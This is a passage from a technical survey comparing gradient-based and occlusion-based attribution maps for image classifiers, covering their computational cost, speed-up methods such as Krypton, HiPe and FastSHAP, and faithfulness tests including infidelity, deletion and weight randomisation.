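| Method | Error in the channels' drops | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation-CAM | 0 | 0.145 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 |

The one-gradient estimate differed from the measured drops by 8.5 per cent, which is good agreement for a single backward pass. Since XGrad-CAM uses the same gradient as Grad-CAM, this suggests that most of Grad-CAM's error comes from averaging the gradient too early. Fu and colleagues note that the relative error can be large for individual channels, usually ones that hardly affect the score.

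Ablation-CAM's first error is zero by definition. Its second error shows that the exact drops don't add up to the class score, partly because channels interact. The experiment removed one channel at a time, so it doesn't show how well the estimate predicts the effect of removing many together.

Fu and colleagues also report that the approximation breaks down in earlier layers. As evidence, they show that bias terms contribute a large share of the class score in those layers. A large share prevents the estimates from adding up to the score, but it needn't make any single estimate wrong. In a linear network with large biases, every estimated drop is exact. The estimates probably do get worse in earlier layers, because those layers are followed by more ReLUs that can switch on or off.

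### Do measured drops give better heatmaps?

Closer agreement with the measured drops improved the heatmaps only slightly. When Fu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring 20 per cent of each heatmap, the class probability fell by 46.9 per cent for Grad-CAM, 49.1 per cent for XGrad-CAM and 48.4 per cent for Ablation-CAM. A larger fall is better, so Ablation-CAM's measured drops had no advantage over XGrad-CAM's estimates.

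In supplementary experiments, Desai and Ramaswamy did the reverse and kept only the highest-scoring pixels, so a smaller fall is better. The last column gives the share of images on which each method did better, excluding ties.

| Network and share of pixels kept | Fall with Ablation-CAM | Fall with Grad-CAM | Ablation-CAM better / Grad-CAM better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 30% | 77.2% | 81.3% | 56.7% / 34.2% |
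| VGG-16, 30% | 38.9% | 43.4% | 48.9% / 32.8% |
| ResNet-50, 20% | 31.0% | 31.7% | 40.1% / 34.8% |

As the theory predicts, Ablation-CAM had a clear advantage on AlexNet and VGG-16, which have several fully connected layers, and almost none on ResNet-50. But the two methods tied on only about a quarter of the ResNet-50 images, whereas identical weights would have produced ties on all of them. The normalisation may explain this. According to Fu and colleagues, the original Ablation-CAM divides each drop by roughly the class score instead of the channel's summed activation, so a strongly active channel counts twice, once in its weight and once in its feature map.

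Desai and Ramaswamy also show photographs for which the class output had saturated and Grad-CAM highlighted objects of other classes. XGrad-CAM would have the same weakness, since it uses the same local gradient. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) replaces that gradient with a term based on integrated gradients, because local gradients underestimate how sensitive the output is to the features.

Wang and colleagues argue against gradient weights with an example. The channel with the highest Grad-CAM weight, 0.035, raised the class score less than channels with weights of 0.027 and 0.021 when each channel's region was shown alone. This comparison is not quite fair, because a Grad-CAM weight is an effect per unit of activation and the example ignores how active each channel was. It also compares removing a channel with showing a region on its own.

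On VGG-16, Wang and colleagues report that the class probability fell by an average of 31.5 per cent when the network was given only the part of the image highlighted by Score-CAM, compared with 47.8 per cent for Grad-CAM. The test favours Score-CAM because that method sets its weights by running the network on the same kind of masked images.

### From feature maps back to the image

Even exact weights produce only a coarse grid of scores, 14 × 14 for VGG-16 and 7 × 7 for ResNet-50. CAM methods interpolate this grid to make a heatmap the size of the image, so each VGG-16 score covers roughly 16 × 16 pixels. But an activation in that layer can depend on a region of 196 × 196 pixels, called its receptive field, which is most of a 224 × 224 image. The pixels near the centre of that region usually matter most, so enlarging the grid may still be a reasonable approximation.

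Zhang and Günther tested this assumption with their method, FAME (Feature Activation Map Explanation). For one position in the last feature maps, they repeatedly changed the image in the direction that pushed all the activations there towards zero. They assumed that the pixels that changed most were the ones that influence that position. In a photograph of a bear, some positions in ResNet-101's 7 × 7 grid depended on a small area such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background.

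In face-recognition networks, the receptive fields were also displaced. Positions along the top of the grid in two deeper networks responded mainly to the centre of the face, whereas those in a shallower network responded to more fixed local areas. Displacement is a more serious problem for a heatmap than a large receptive field, because it puts the highlight in the wrong place rather than only blurring the explanation.

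Zhang and Günther presented only example images and did not measure how large the receptive fields typically are or how far they are displaced. Their procedure also identifies the pixels that can most easily suppress an activation, which may differ from the pixels that produced it. The examples show that an enlarged map can mislead, but not how often it does.

FAME can also explain a class score directly, by changing the image to lower the logit and mapping the size of the changes. On ImageNet, removing the 10 per cent of pixels that FAME ranked highest gave a performance-loss score of 0.425, compared with 0.267 for Grad-CAM. At 50 per cent, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, 2.256 to 2.167. Working at pixel level therefore helped to find the most important pixels but made little difference for larger regions.

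Grad-CAM's heatmaps agree only loosely with occlusion maps. Their average rank correlation over 2,510 photographs was 0.254, where 1 would mean the same ranking, although the Grad-CAM paper calls the two "very similar" for a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, correlated even less with occlusion maps, at 0.168. Weak agreement is unsurprising, because Grad-CAM and occlusion remove different things. Occlusion affects every channel in one part of the image, whereas a channel's weight describes one pattern across the whole image. XGrad-CAM's 8.5 per cent error on VGG-16 is therefore little guide to how well its heatmap would match an occlusion map.

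## How much time do gradients save compared with other ways of speeding up occlusion?

Computing one gradient takes about as much work as two forward passes, while a fine occlusion map takes thousands. Methods that average many gradients save much less and can take more compute than an exact but coarse occlusion map. Several other methods speed up occlusion but still run the classifier on altered images, so they can detect effects that a gradient at the original image misses.

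### Counting the work

A backward pass that computes only the gradient with respect to the image takes about as much computation as a forward pass, because each convolution uses the same weights and about as many multiplications in both directions. Training also requires gradients with respect to the weights, which add roughly the computation of another forward pass but are unnecessary for attribution. One image gradient requires a forward and a backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

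| Method | Cost in forward passes | Example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with P patches | P + 1 | 29 × 29 patch, stride 3, P = 4,356 | 4,357 |
| One gradient | 2 | – | 2 |
| Integrated gradients with K steps | 2K | K = 50 | 100 |
| SmoothGrad with N copies | 2N | N = 50 | 100 |
| Coarse occlusion | P + 1 | 32 × 32 patches side by side, P = 49 | 50 |

An exact map of P patches takes no more compute than integrated gradients with K steps when P + 1 is at most 2K. Fifty steps take as much compute as an exact map of 99 patches, twice as many as the coarse map in the table needs. If the 32 × 32 patches overlap by half, there are 169 of them, which take as much compute as 85 steps. The 64 × 64 window with stride 8 that Petsiuk and colleagues tested has 441 positions, equivalent to 221 steps. Integrated gradients usually takes 20 to 300 steps, so a user who wants to know the effect of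 hiding large patches may as well measure it directly. Gradients take far less compute for pixel-level detail, because occluding every pixel separately takes 50,176 passes.

Occlusion compares better with gradient methods when a user wants to explain several classes. One set of occluded images gives a map for every class because each forward pass returns the scores of all classes, whereas each backward pass explains only one output. Explaining the five most probable classes with 50-step integrated gradients takes 300 passes (50 forward and 250 backward). Occlusion with the 169 overlapping patches takes 170 forward passes to produce all five maps.

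Gradients also save less in measured time than they do based on the counts. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) timed several methods on an Nvidia RTX 2060 graphics card in *Believe The HiPe*. The plain gradient took 0.06 seconds per image, and RISE, which uses 8,000 masks by default, took 25.87 seconds. RISE therefore took about 430 times as long, rather than the 4,000 times expected from the counts. It needed only 3.2 milliseconds per masked image, probably because it processes masks in large batches, while a single image leaves much of the card idle.

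### Memory

A forward pass can discard a layer's values as soon as the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs many of them again, for example to determine which ReLUs were active. In VGG-16, the 13.6 million ReLU outputs for one image take up 54 megabytes at 32-bit precision. A forward pass needs at most about 26 megabytes at once, for the outputs of the first two layers. A GPU can therefore hold about twice as many occluded images as images awaiting a backward pass, and the difference grows with the number of layers. Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory needed by storing only some layers' outputs and recomputing the rest, which adds about one forward pass.

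Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, measured how much memory and time attribution methods need on models that answer questions about images. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a gradient-based method called IGOS++ used 93.9 gigabytes, or 18.9 with checkpointing and other memory-saving settings. Two methods that use only forward passes needed 13.4 gigabytes, most of which holds the model's weights. The times were closer, at 22.5 seconds for IGOS++ and 17.0 and 22.3 for the forward-only methods. A user with too little memory may be unable to compute gradients on a model this large.

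### Reusing unchanged results

Ordinary occlusion repeats a great deal of work because neighbouring occluded images share most of their pixels. *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations* (2018) presents Krypton, a tool that avoids much of this repetition in convolutional networks:

1. Run the network on the original image and store the output of every layer.
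2. For each patch position, work out which part of the first layer's output the patch can affect.
3. Recompute only that part, and take all other values from the stored output.
4. Repeat this for each later layer, where the affected part is usually a larger share of the output.
5. Run the fully connected layers in full, because the patch can affect all their outputs.

If the affected region is w values wide, a filter of width k with stride s spreads it to (w + k − 1)/s values, rounded up. In VGG-16, a 16-pixel patch affects an 18-value-wide region of the first layer's 224-value-wide output. By the last convolutional layer, the region covers the full 14-value width. By this formula, a patch in the middle of the image requires about 15 per cent of the usual multiplications across all convolutions, which limits the speed-up to roughly seven times.

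The resulting map is identical to the ordinary occlusion map. Krypton also offers two shortcuts that change the map. The first stops the affected region from growing beyond a set share of each layer's output, because the values at the region's edges usually depend least on the patch. The second computes a coarse map with a large stride, then uses the original stride only in the regions with the largest drops.

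The table shows the speed-up over ordinary batched occlusion for a 16 × 16 patch with stride 4. The processor was an Intel i7-6700 and the graphics card an Nvidia Titan X.

| Network | Exact map, processor / graphics card | Both shortcuts, retinal scans | Both shortcuts, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5.4 / 3.9 | 34.5 / 16.0 | 19.9 / 11.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1 / 1.6 | 14.8 / 6.2 | 8.5 / 4.4 |
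| Inception v3 | 1.5 / 0.7 | 8.0 / 4.5 | 4.7 / 2.6 |

The paper's headline speedups of 5 and 35 times are its best CPU results, both for VGG-16. On the GPU, the exact version made occlusion slower for Inception v3. Copying many small regions in memory takes time on a GPU, and a first implementation without custom code was slower than ordinary occlusion.

Occlusion with a 16 × 16 patch and stride 4 requires a forward pass at each of 2,809 positions. Even with the largest ImageNet speedup on the graphics card, 11.2 times, this would take as long as about 250 forward passes, or 125 gradients.

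Krypton lets users set a target for how closely a map must match the exact one, measured by the structural similarity index, an image-comparison score that equals 1 for a perfect match. With a target of 0.9, about 80 per cent of maps exceeded the target and none fell more than 0.1 below it. Krypton calibrates only the first shortcut this way. For the second, the user chooses a speed-up and the share of the image to refine, and Krypton does not check how much the map changes.

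Reuse would help little in most vision transformers, because the first attention layer can spread a patch's effect to every token.

### Refining only the regions that matter

Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe), from Cooper and colleagues, saves time by hiding fewer regions. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on closed models and transformers.

For a 224 × 224 image, HiPe starts with an 8 × 8 grid and hides 49 overlapping blocks, each two by two cells (56 pixels wide). It fills each block with the block's average colour, runs the classifier and adds any drop in the output to the map at the block's position. (The printed formula adds the drop everywhere except at the block, which must be a mistake.) Only regions that score at least halfway between the map's lowest and highest values go on to the next round, where the blocks are half as wide.

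Under the published stopping rule, the rounds for this image size use blocks of 56, 28 and 14 pixels. Without the threshold, these rounds would take 49 + 225 + 961 = 1,235 forward passes. The threshold removes many of these passes when the important region is small.

HiPe took 0.94 seconds per image on ResNet-50, about 16 times slower than the plain gradient. Its claimed speedup of over 20 times is relative to RISE and Extremal Perturbation, a mask-optimisation method that took 53.4 seconds. Cooper and colleagues did not time sliding-window occlusion.

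On photographs from the COCO dataset, HiPe's insertion score was 0.68, compared with 0.65 for RISE and 0.62 for the plain gradient. Its deletion score was 0.43, better than the gradient's 0.46 but worse than RISE's 0.40.

The resulting map adds up drops in the output from blocks of different sizes and leaves out increases, so it isn't an exact occlusion map for any one patch size. Cooper and colleagues also note that HiPe hides one place at a time and so misses regions that matter only in combination. In a photograph of two dogs, for example, hiding either one may cause no drop, so HiPe may refine neither. A single gradient has the same weakness, but RISE can detect both dogs because it hides many places at once.

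### Training a network to produce the map

Another approach moves most of the computation to a training phase. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network, the explainer, to estimate an image's Shapley values for every class in one forward pass.

The training needs no Shapley values to copy. Each step draws an image x, a class and a random set S of visible regions, with the same probabilities that KernelSHAP uses as weights. It then adjusts the explainer to reduce

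**(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φ(i))², summed over the regions i in S,**

where φ(i) is the explainer's score for region i and v(∅) is the output with everything hidden. KernelSHAP solves this regression from scratch for each image, whereas FastSHAP learns one solution for all images. A final correction divides any gap between the scores' total and the required total equally among the regions. Jethani and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the best possible explainer returns the exact Shapley values.

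By default, the outputs v(S) come from a third network, the surrogate, which is trained to predict the original classifier's output from partly hidden inputs. Using the surrogate avoids averaging over many replacement values, but the explanation then depends on how closely the surrogate matches the classifier and on the explainer's errors.

On three tables of news, census and bankruptcy data, each with at most 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per example to match FastSHAP's accuracy. On images, Jethani and colleagues report that FastSHAP did better than integrated gradients and Grad-CAM on tests that keep or remove the highest-scoring regions.

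The computation used for training matters most when comparing an explainer with gradients. Suppose a user trains an explainer on 10,000 images for 50 rounds, with 32 random sets per image in each round. (Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 sets per example for their tables.) This takes 16 million surrogate evaluations, not counting the training of the two extra networks. If all the networks are about the same size, the explainer saves enough computation to offset these evaluations after about 3,700 images if it replaces the 4,356-patch occlusion map, and after about 160,000 if it replaces 50-step integrated gradients. If it replaces a single gradient, it saves only one forward pass per image and would need 16 million images to offset them.

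A trained explainer therefore suits a service that very often explains the decisions of the same classifier, but a new classifier needs a new explainer. Cooper and colleagues also object that a separately trained network is detached from the classifier it explains, and that developers may be tempted to tune it until the maps look sensible to people.

### Optimising a mask with integrated gradients

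Mask optimisation uses gradients to decide what to hide and evaluates the result on altered images. Fong and Vedaldi proposed the basic version in 2017. Let M be a mask with values between 0 (replaced) and 1 (visible), and let v be a blurred copy of the image. The method searches for the mask that minimises

**f(M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ v) + λ₁ × (amount hidden) + λ₂ × (roughness of the mask).**

The first term favours masks that lower the class score, and the other two favour small, smooth hidden regions. The search usually takes hundreds of gradient steps and can stop at a poor solution, for example when the score hardly changes near the current mask and the gradient gives no useful direction.

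*Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) introduced I-GOS, which uses integrated gradients to choose the direction of each change to the mask. It averages gradients over about 20 masks between the current mask and one that blurs the whole image, because the fully blurred image is known to have a low class score. I-GOS tries a large step first, runs the classifier on the result and shortens the step until the objective has fallen enough. If the step reaches a set minimum, I-GOS takes it even if the objective hasn't fallen enough, so not every step has been confirmed by a forward pass.

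The table gives results for ResNet-50 at full resolution, with times on one Nvidia 1080 Ti. "Mask" is Fong and Vedaldi's method.

| Method | Seconds per image | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | under 1 | 0.091 | 0.292 |
| I-GOS | 6.07 | 0.042 | 0.585 |
| Mask | 17.03 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| RISE | 61.77 | 0.120 | 0.564 |

I-GOS took 13 steps on average, or about 260 gradients, which take as much compute as 520 forward passes, not counting the step-size tests. That is slightly more than the 442 passes for the 64 × 64 occlusion window. I-GOS is faster than RISE, but a coarse occlusion map would have taken a similar time.

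Both mask methods have an advantage on the deletion score because they search directly for regions whose removal lowers the output. An optimised mask can also exploit the classifier's weaknesses, as an adversarial example does. When Qi and colleagues removed the smoothness term on VGG-19, the deletion score improved slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031, but the insertion score fell from 0.525 to 0.371. I-GOS also works poorly when the classifier is wrong or gives the class a probability below 0.01.

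An I-GOS mask shows which pixels lower the score when hidden together, so it accounts for some interactions that single-patch occlusion misses, but it doesn't show how much each region contributes. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that IGOS++, the successor to I-GOS, raised the insertion score from 59 to 72 per cent at full resolution.

### Starting a search from a good set of regions

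Gu and colleagues search over whole regions instead of optimising a continuous mask. They divide each image into about 64 superpixels and build on Greedy, which starts with the whole image hidden and repeatedly reveals the superpixel that raises the class score most. Greedy ranks every superpixel but takes about 4,100 forward passes, nearly as many as the 4,356-patch occlusion map.

Greedy selection chooses one region at a time and can miss a combination that works well. Gu and colleagues therefore give it a better starting set, which they find with either CoPAIR or TRACE. Neither method uses gradients. CoPAIR merges the superpixels into larger groups and tests single groups and pairs. TRACE tests 32 random sets of eight superpixels, keeps the best seven sets and makes their superpixels more likely to appear in the next 32. After five rounds, or at most 160 forward passes, it returns the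 best set it has tested.

The table shows results on correctly classified ImageNet photographs with ResNet-101. PhaseWin is a faster version of Greedy that doesn't rescore every remaining region after each choice.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 | – |
| IGOS++ | 0.484 | 0.356 | – |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | – |
| PhaseWin | 0.804 | 0.148 | 1,750 |
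| Greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| TRACE, then Greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |

TRACE used about 9 per cent fewer forward passes than Greedy and slightly improved the insertion score, but worsened the deletion score. The large lead over the other methods is partly due to the test, because Greedy builds its ranking by the same kind of insertion that the test measures. IGOS++ scored barely better than the plain gradient here, far below its earlier results, so its settings may not have suited this network or the division into superpixels.

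Gu and colleagues came close to testing a gradient-based starting set for Greedy. On 100 photographs with CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained on captioned images, they first optimised a continuous mask for 25 steps, presumably by gradient descent, and then started Greedy from the mask's highest-scoring superpixels. Three versions of this scored between 0.812 and 0.821 on insertion, compared with 0.825 to 0.827 for random starting sets, 0.839 for Greedy alone and 0.872 for TRACE. The optimised masks therefore gave worse starting sets than random selection, although the experiment covers only one way of choosing regions with gradients.

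A simpler combination would use one gradient to estimate the effect of every patch and then measure only the most promising quarter exactly. For a 16 × 16 patch with stride 4, that takes about 704 forward passes instead of 2,809. Krypton's second shortcut takes about 898 passes without a gradient, using 196 for a first map with stride 16 and the rest to measure the most promising quarter at the original stride. Using the gradient therefore saves only about a fifth of that work, and in a saturated region it can leave an important patch untested.

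## How faithful are the approximate maps?

Gradient-based maps agree closely with exact maps for small networks that behave almost linearly, but less closely for deep image classifiers. The same map can do well on one faithfulness test and badly on another, and results also vary with the network and the replacement value.

### Measuring agreement

The Pearson correlation between two maps is 1 if one map is a scaled and shifted copy of the other. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 whenever both maps rank the patches in the same order. If every estimated drop is half the true drop, both correlations are therefore 1, but the relative error in the estimated drops, which Fu and colleagues reported for feature maps, is 50 per cent.

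A high rank correlation is enough to find the most important patches, but predicting how far the class score would fall requires a small error.

### Removing several pixels at once

Ancona and colleagues designed a test called sensitivity-n that applies to sets of any size. A map satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

**Σ R(i) = f(x) − f(x with S removed), summed over the features i in S,**

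where R(i) is the map's score for feature i. The exact single-pixel occlusion map satisfies this for n = 1 by definition. Integrated gradients satisfies it when n is the total number of features, which is the completeness property described earlier.

Because no map satisfies the condition for every n on a non-linear network, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came to satisfying it. For each image and each n, they removed 100 random sets of n features and correlated the drops in the output with the sums of the removed features' scores. They increased n from one to about 80 per cent of all features and averaged the correlations over 1,000 examples from each dataset. Every method used zero as the replacement value.

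The experiments on handwritten digits used a fully connected network and a small convolutional network, each trained with four different activation functions. Other experiments used a convolutional network with 80.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs, and two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative.

With n = 1, the drop in the output is the exact occlusion score of one pixel, so the test measures agreement with the exact single-pixel map. In some cases, such as the fully connected digit network with tanh activations, gradient × input approximated occlusion better than the other gradient methods. Ancona and colleagues infer that the slope at each pixel's actual value was close to its average slope between that value and zero. On Inception v3, all the gradient methods were poor at predicting whether removing a pixel would raise or lower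 the output.

The correlation for the exact single-pixel map fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. On simple networks it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets, but Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effects of many features. The exact map's advantage shrinks as the removed set grows, and can disappear, because adding up single-pixel scores leaves out interactions between pixels.

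All methods gave the same scores on the shallower film-review network, and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n, because the network was nearly linear. LRP failed on networks with sigmoid and SoftPlus activations. Both functions are positive at zero, so the ratio of output to input that LRP uses can become extremely large.

The correlations can also hide errors in the sums. Take the function x₁x₂ + 2x₃ with all three pixels equal to 1. The exact single-pixel scores are 1, 1 and 2. Summing these scores for each of the three pairs gives predicted drops of 2, 3 and 3, while the true drops are 1, 3 and 3. The correlation is still 1, although the first prediction is twice the true drop.

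Another limitation is that the removed pixels are scattered at random over the image, whereas a patch covers neighbouring pixels. Removing a random tenth of a photograph's pixels would rarely hide a dog's eye completely, but a patch can. The results therefore don't show how closely an estimated patch map matches an exact one. Measuring that match on 100 photographs with VGG-16, using the 29 × 29 patch and stride of 3 from earlier, would take about 435,700 forward passes, or two and a half hours on the old K80 card.

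The results on ImageNet networks from earlier sections are mixed. The μFidelity correlation of 0.36 for gradient × input on ResNet-50 accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in the drops. The 8.5 per cent error for removing VGG-16's feature maps is much better, but that estimate involves far fewer non-linear steps.

### A comparison from genomics

*Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* (Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi, 2024) compares Taylor estimates with exact maps in genomics. The network reads 251 letters of DNA and predicts how accessible the sequence is in 81 types of mouse cell. An exact map replaces each letter with each of the three alternatives, which takes 753 forward passes. The network's input has one value for each possible letter at each position, so the Taylor estimate for changing A to C is the derivative for C minus the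 derivative for A. Over 741,798 pairs of maps, the average correlation was 0.7. It fell to 0.61 when the network used ReLUs and to 0.66 when it used max pooling, both of which are common in image classifiers. During training, the correlation peaked at 0.85 and then fell to 0.71 as the predictions improved, which Sasse and colleagues tentatively attribute to the network learning non-linear effects. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* applies the same formula to RNA and identifies saturation as the formula's main limitation. These results may not carry over to images, because a mutation changes one position and produces another valid sequence, while covering a patch changes many colour values at once and often produces an image unlike any in the training data.

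### Infidelity on an AI-image detector

Infidelity, a test of faithfulness that Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how well a map predicts the effects of random changes to the input. When the changes hide random sets of regions,

**infidelity = average of (c × Σ R(i) − actual drop)²,**

where the sum runs over the hidden regions and c converts the map's units into those of the classifier. A lower value is better. If the scores are one-gradient estimates and c is 1, infidelity is the mean squared error of the Taylor approximation.

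In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews and tested whether heatmaps could serve as evidence for its decisions. On 184 images, they measured an infidelity of 3.31 for integrated gradients, 2.14 for Grad-CAM and 1.22 for Grad-CAM++, a variant with different channel weights. Control maps that ignore the detector scored about 1.1 to 1.2. Their standard controls were random noise, a bright spot in the centre and the edges in the image.

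Integrated gradients therefore predicted the size of the drops worse than control maps that contain no information about the detector. Part of this gap may come from the infidelity formula, because the control maps have no negative scores. Suppose that hiding a random fifth of an image lowers the output by 1, 2 or 3, each equally often. A map with the same score everywhere predicts the same drop every time. With the best value of c, that prediction is 2 and the infidelity is 0.67. If a map's positive and negative scores instead cancel on average and are unrelated to the drops, the best value of c is zero, so the map predicts no drop and its infidelity is 4.67. This is seven times as high, although neither map contains information about which regions matter. Allowing a constant term in the prediction would remove the difference.

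Infidelity also depends on how the test changes the image. The map whose scores best fit the outputs in a linear regression has the lowest infidelity. As shown earlier, SmoothGrad gives the slopes of such a regression when the changes are Gaussian noise, so a test that adds this noise favours SmoothGrad. A test that hides superpixels favours LIME for the same reason.

Kuturin and colleagues ran this test only on gradient-based methods and the controls, so it doesn't show whether an exact occlusion map would have predicted the drops better.

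### Deletion tests on the same detector

Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of a map's scores, so a map can do well even if it predicts the size of the drops in the model's output badly. Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 maps on a vision-transformer version of their detector. They blurred image regions in the order each map gave, averaged the drop in the detector's score over several stages, and subtracted the result for a random map. A positive value means the map found important regions better than chance.

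| Map | 200 photographs with AI edits | 60 fully generated images | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 | 0.106 | 15.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 44.9 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 2.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.069 | 9.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 1.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.1 |
| Bright spot in the centre | 0.037 | −0.058 | under 0.1 |

Integrated gradients kept about two thirds of occlusion's advantage on the edited photographs and three fifths on the generated images, and was 43 times faster. The size of the gap between the two methods is uncertain because their 95 per cent intervals overlap on both sets. Grad-CAM was even faster but no better than a random map.

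Occlusion may have an advantage in deletion tests because they use the same operation. If a test hides the same patches with the same replacement value, the highest-scoring patch in the exact map causes the largest possible drop at the first step. This isn't guaranteed at later steps, when other patches are already missing. When Ancona and colleagues tested a handwritten zero, removing pixels in the order given by single-pixel occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order given by integrated gradients had the larger effect.

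Kuturin and colleagues used blur in both the occlusion map and the deletion test, which they acknowledge favours perturbation methods. As a check, they replaced the blur in the test with the average colour, using an earlier version of the detector. A method that blurs one superpixel at a time then went from doing worse than a random map to doing better. If the shared blur had inflated the method's score, the score should have fallen instead. But neither result differed reliably from zero, so the check is weak evidence either way.

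The classifier also affects the results. The earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map reliably beat a random one on them. On the later detector, 12 of the 17 maps reliably beat a random one on edited photographs, and eight did on generated images. The test cannot separate good maps from bad ones when a classifier's output hardly changes regardless of the order in which regions are removed. A ranking of methods on one network is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another.

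Deletion tests also use images unlike the training data. The classifier's output may fall because the altered image looks strange rather than because it has lost evidence for the class. Insertion tests have a similar problem, because they start with a few sharp fragments on a blurred background. Comparing each map with a random one controls for how much of the image is missing, but not for the shape of the gaps. For many classifiers, filling the gaps with generated content would help. But Kuturin and colleagues point out that this can't work for their detector, because the generated content would add the traces it is meant to detect.

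### Gradient methods under one protocol

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) broadly compares gradient-based methods on one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. It describes both gradients and LRP as weighted sums over paths through the network, with the weights defined by a two-player game, and derives new methods by changing the game's rules.

The experiment used 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. Pixel flipping is a kind of deletion test, so a lower score is better. The table shows the pixel-flipping score for the first 20 per cent of pixels and the share of the map's positive scores that fell on the object. LRP-γ gives more weight to positive contributions, and AttnLRP extends LRP to attention layers. The "Routing Game" is one of the paper's new methods.

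| Method | Pixel flipping | Share on the object | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8.08 | 0.411 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 7.02 | 0.517 | 1.12 |
| LRP-γ | 6.64 | 0.644 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 0.644 | 0.10 |
| KernelSHAP | 7.50 | 0.565 | 6.71 |
| Routing Game | 7.48 | 0.711 | 0.17 |

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, clearly improved on the plain gradient, but the two LRP methods did even better in a tenth of the time or less. KernelSHAP, the only perturbation method in the table, did worse than SmoothGrad even though it ran the network on about 2,200 altered images. It gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so the order within each superpixel is arbitrary. This may disadvantage it in a test that ranks single pixels.

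The Routing Game put the largest share of its map on the object but did worse than SmoothGrad on pixel flipping. Similarly, Kuturin and colleagues' occlusion maps did well on the deletion test but overlapped with the edited regions much less than a bright spot in the centre did.

The pixel-flipping scores in the table probably understate what some methods can achieve. For each adjustable method, the table shows the score for the settings that located objects best on 50 separate images. With settings chosen for faithfulness instead, the Routing Game's pixel-flipping score improved from 7.48 to 6.78. That improvement is larger than the gap between SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP, so changing the settings can affect the score more than changing the method.

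The main comparison can rank gradient methods under one deletion procedure, but it doesn't include sliding-window occlusion, so it doesn't show which method comes closest to an exact occlusion map.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of check in 2018. It replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compares the new maps with the original. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network has learned.

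*Playing the Network Backward* reports that on ViT-B/16, maps made with αβ-LRP, a common LRP rule, still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original maps when every layer was random. This was the highest value among the methods tested. On VGG-16, the value was 0.341 for LRP-ε, the basic LRP rule, which is nearly the same as gradient × input in a ReLU network. But LRP-ε did best on pixel flipping in the same network, so the two tests give conflicting results for this method.

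Multiplying by the input may explain part of the similarity. The pixel values stay the same when the weights change, so gradient × input can keep an image's outlines even if the gradient is random. The network's structure can also preserve patterns, such as the checkerboard that pooling leaves in the gradient.

The αβ-LRP maps were also the most stable under small changes to the image. Their largest relative change averaged 0.166, compared with 1.290 for the plain gradient. Since these maps also changed least when the weights were randomized, some of their stability may come from depending more on the image than on the network. Similarly, Kuturin and colleagues note that their control maps are perfectly stable only because they ignore the detector.

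Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned fresh random noise for every network would pass. A faithful method can also fail the check if the exact occlusion maps for the trained and random networks look alike, since an accurate approximation would then produce similar maps for both. Running the check on exact maps would show how much similarity to expect.

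The paper also compares the calculations behind the maps by measuring how differently two networks weight the paths from output to input, on a scale from 0 (identical weights) to 1 (no paths in common). This distance rose as soon as the first layer became random and levelled off near the value for two fully random networks, even where the maps stayed similar. Some methods therefore lose information about the network when they reduce these paths to a heatmap. The distance can detect this loss, but it doesn't make the heatmap more informative.

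A deletion score alone is not enough to judge a map, because a map can find regions whose removal affects the detector's output without reflecting anything the detector learned about AI-generated images. Attention rollout, for example, came third in Kuturin and colleagues' deletion test, ahead of integrated gradients. It multiplies together the attention weights of the detector's layers, which come from a general-purpose image encoder. Kuturin and colleagues left this encoder unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it to recognise AI-generated images. Attention rollout doesn't use the small network, so randomising that network would leave the map unchanged.

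### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019 because deletion tests use images unlike those the network was trained on. ROAR removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network from scratch on the modified images, and compares its drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random pixels.

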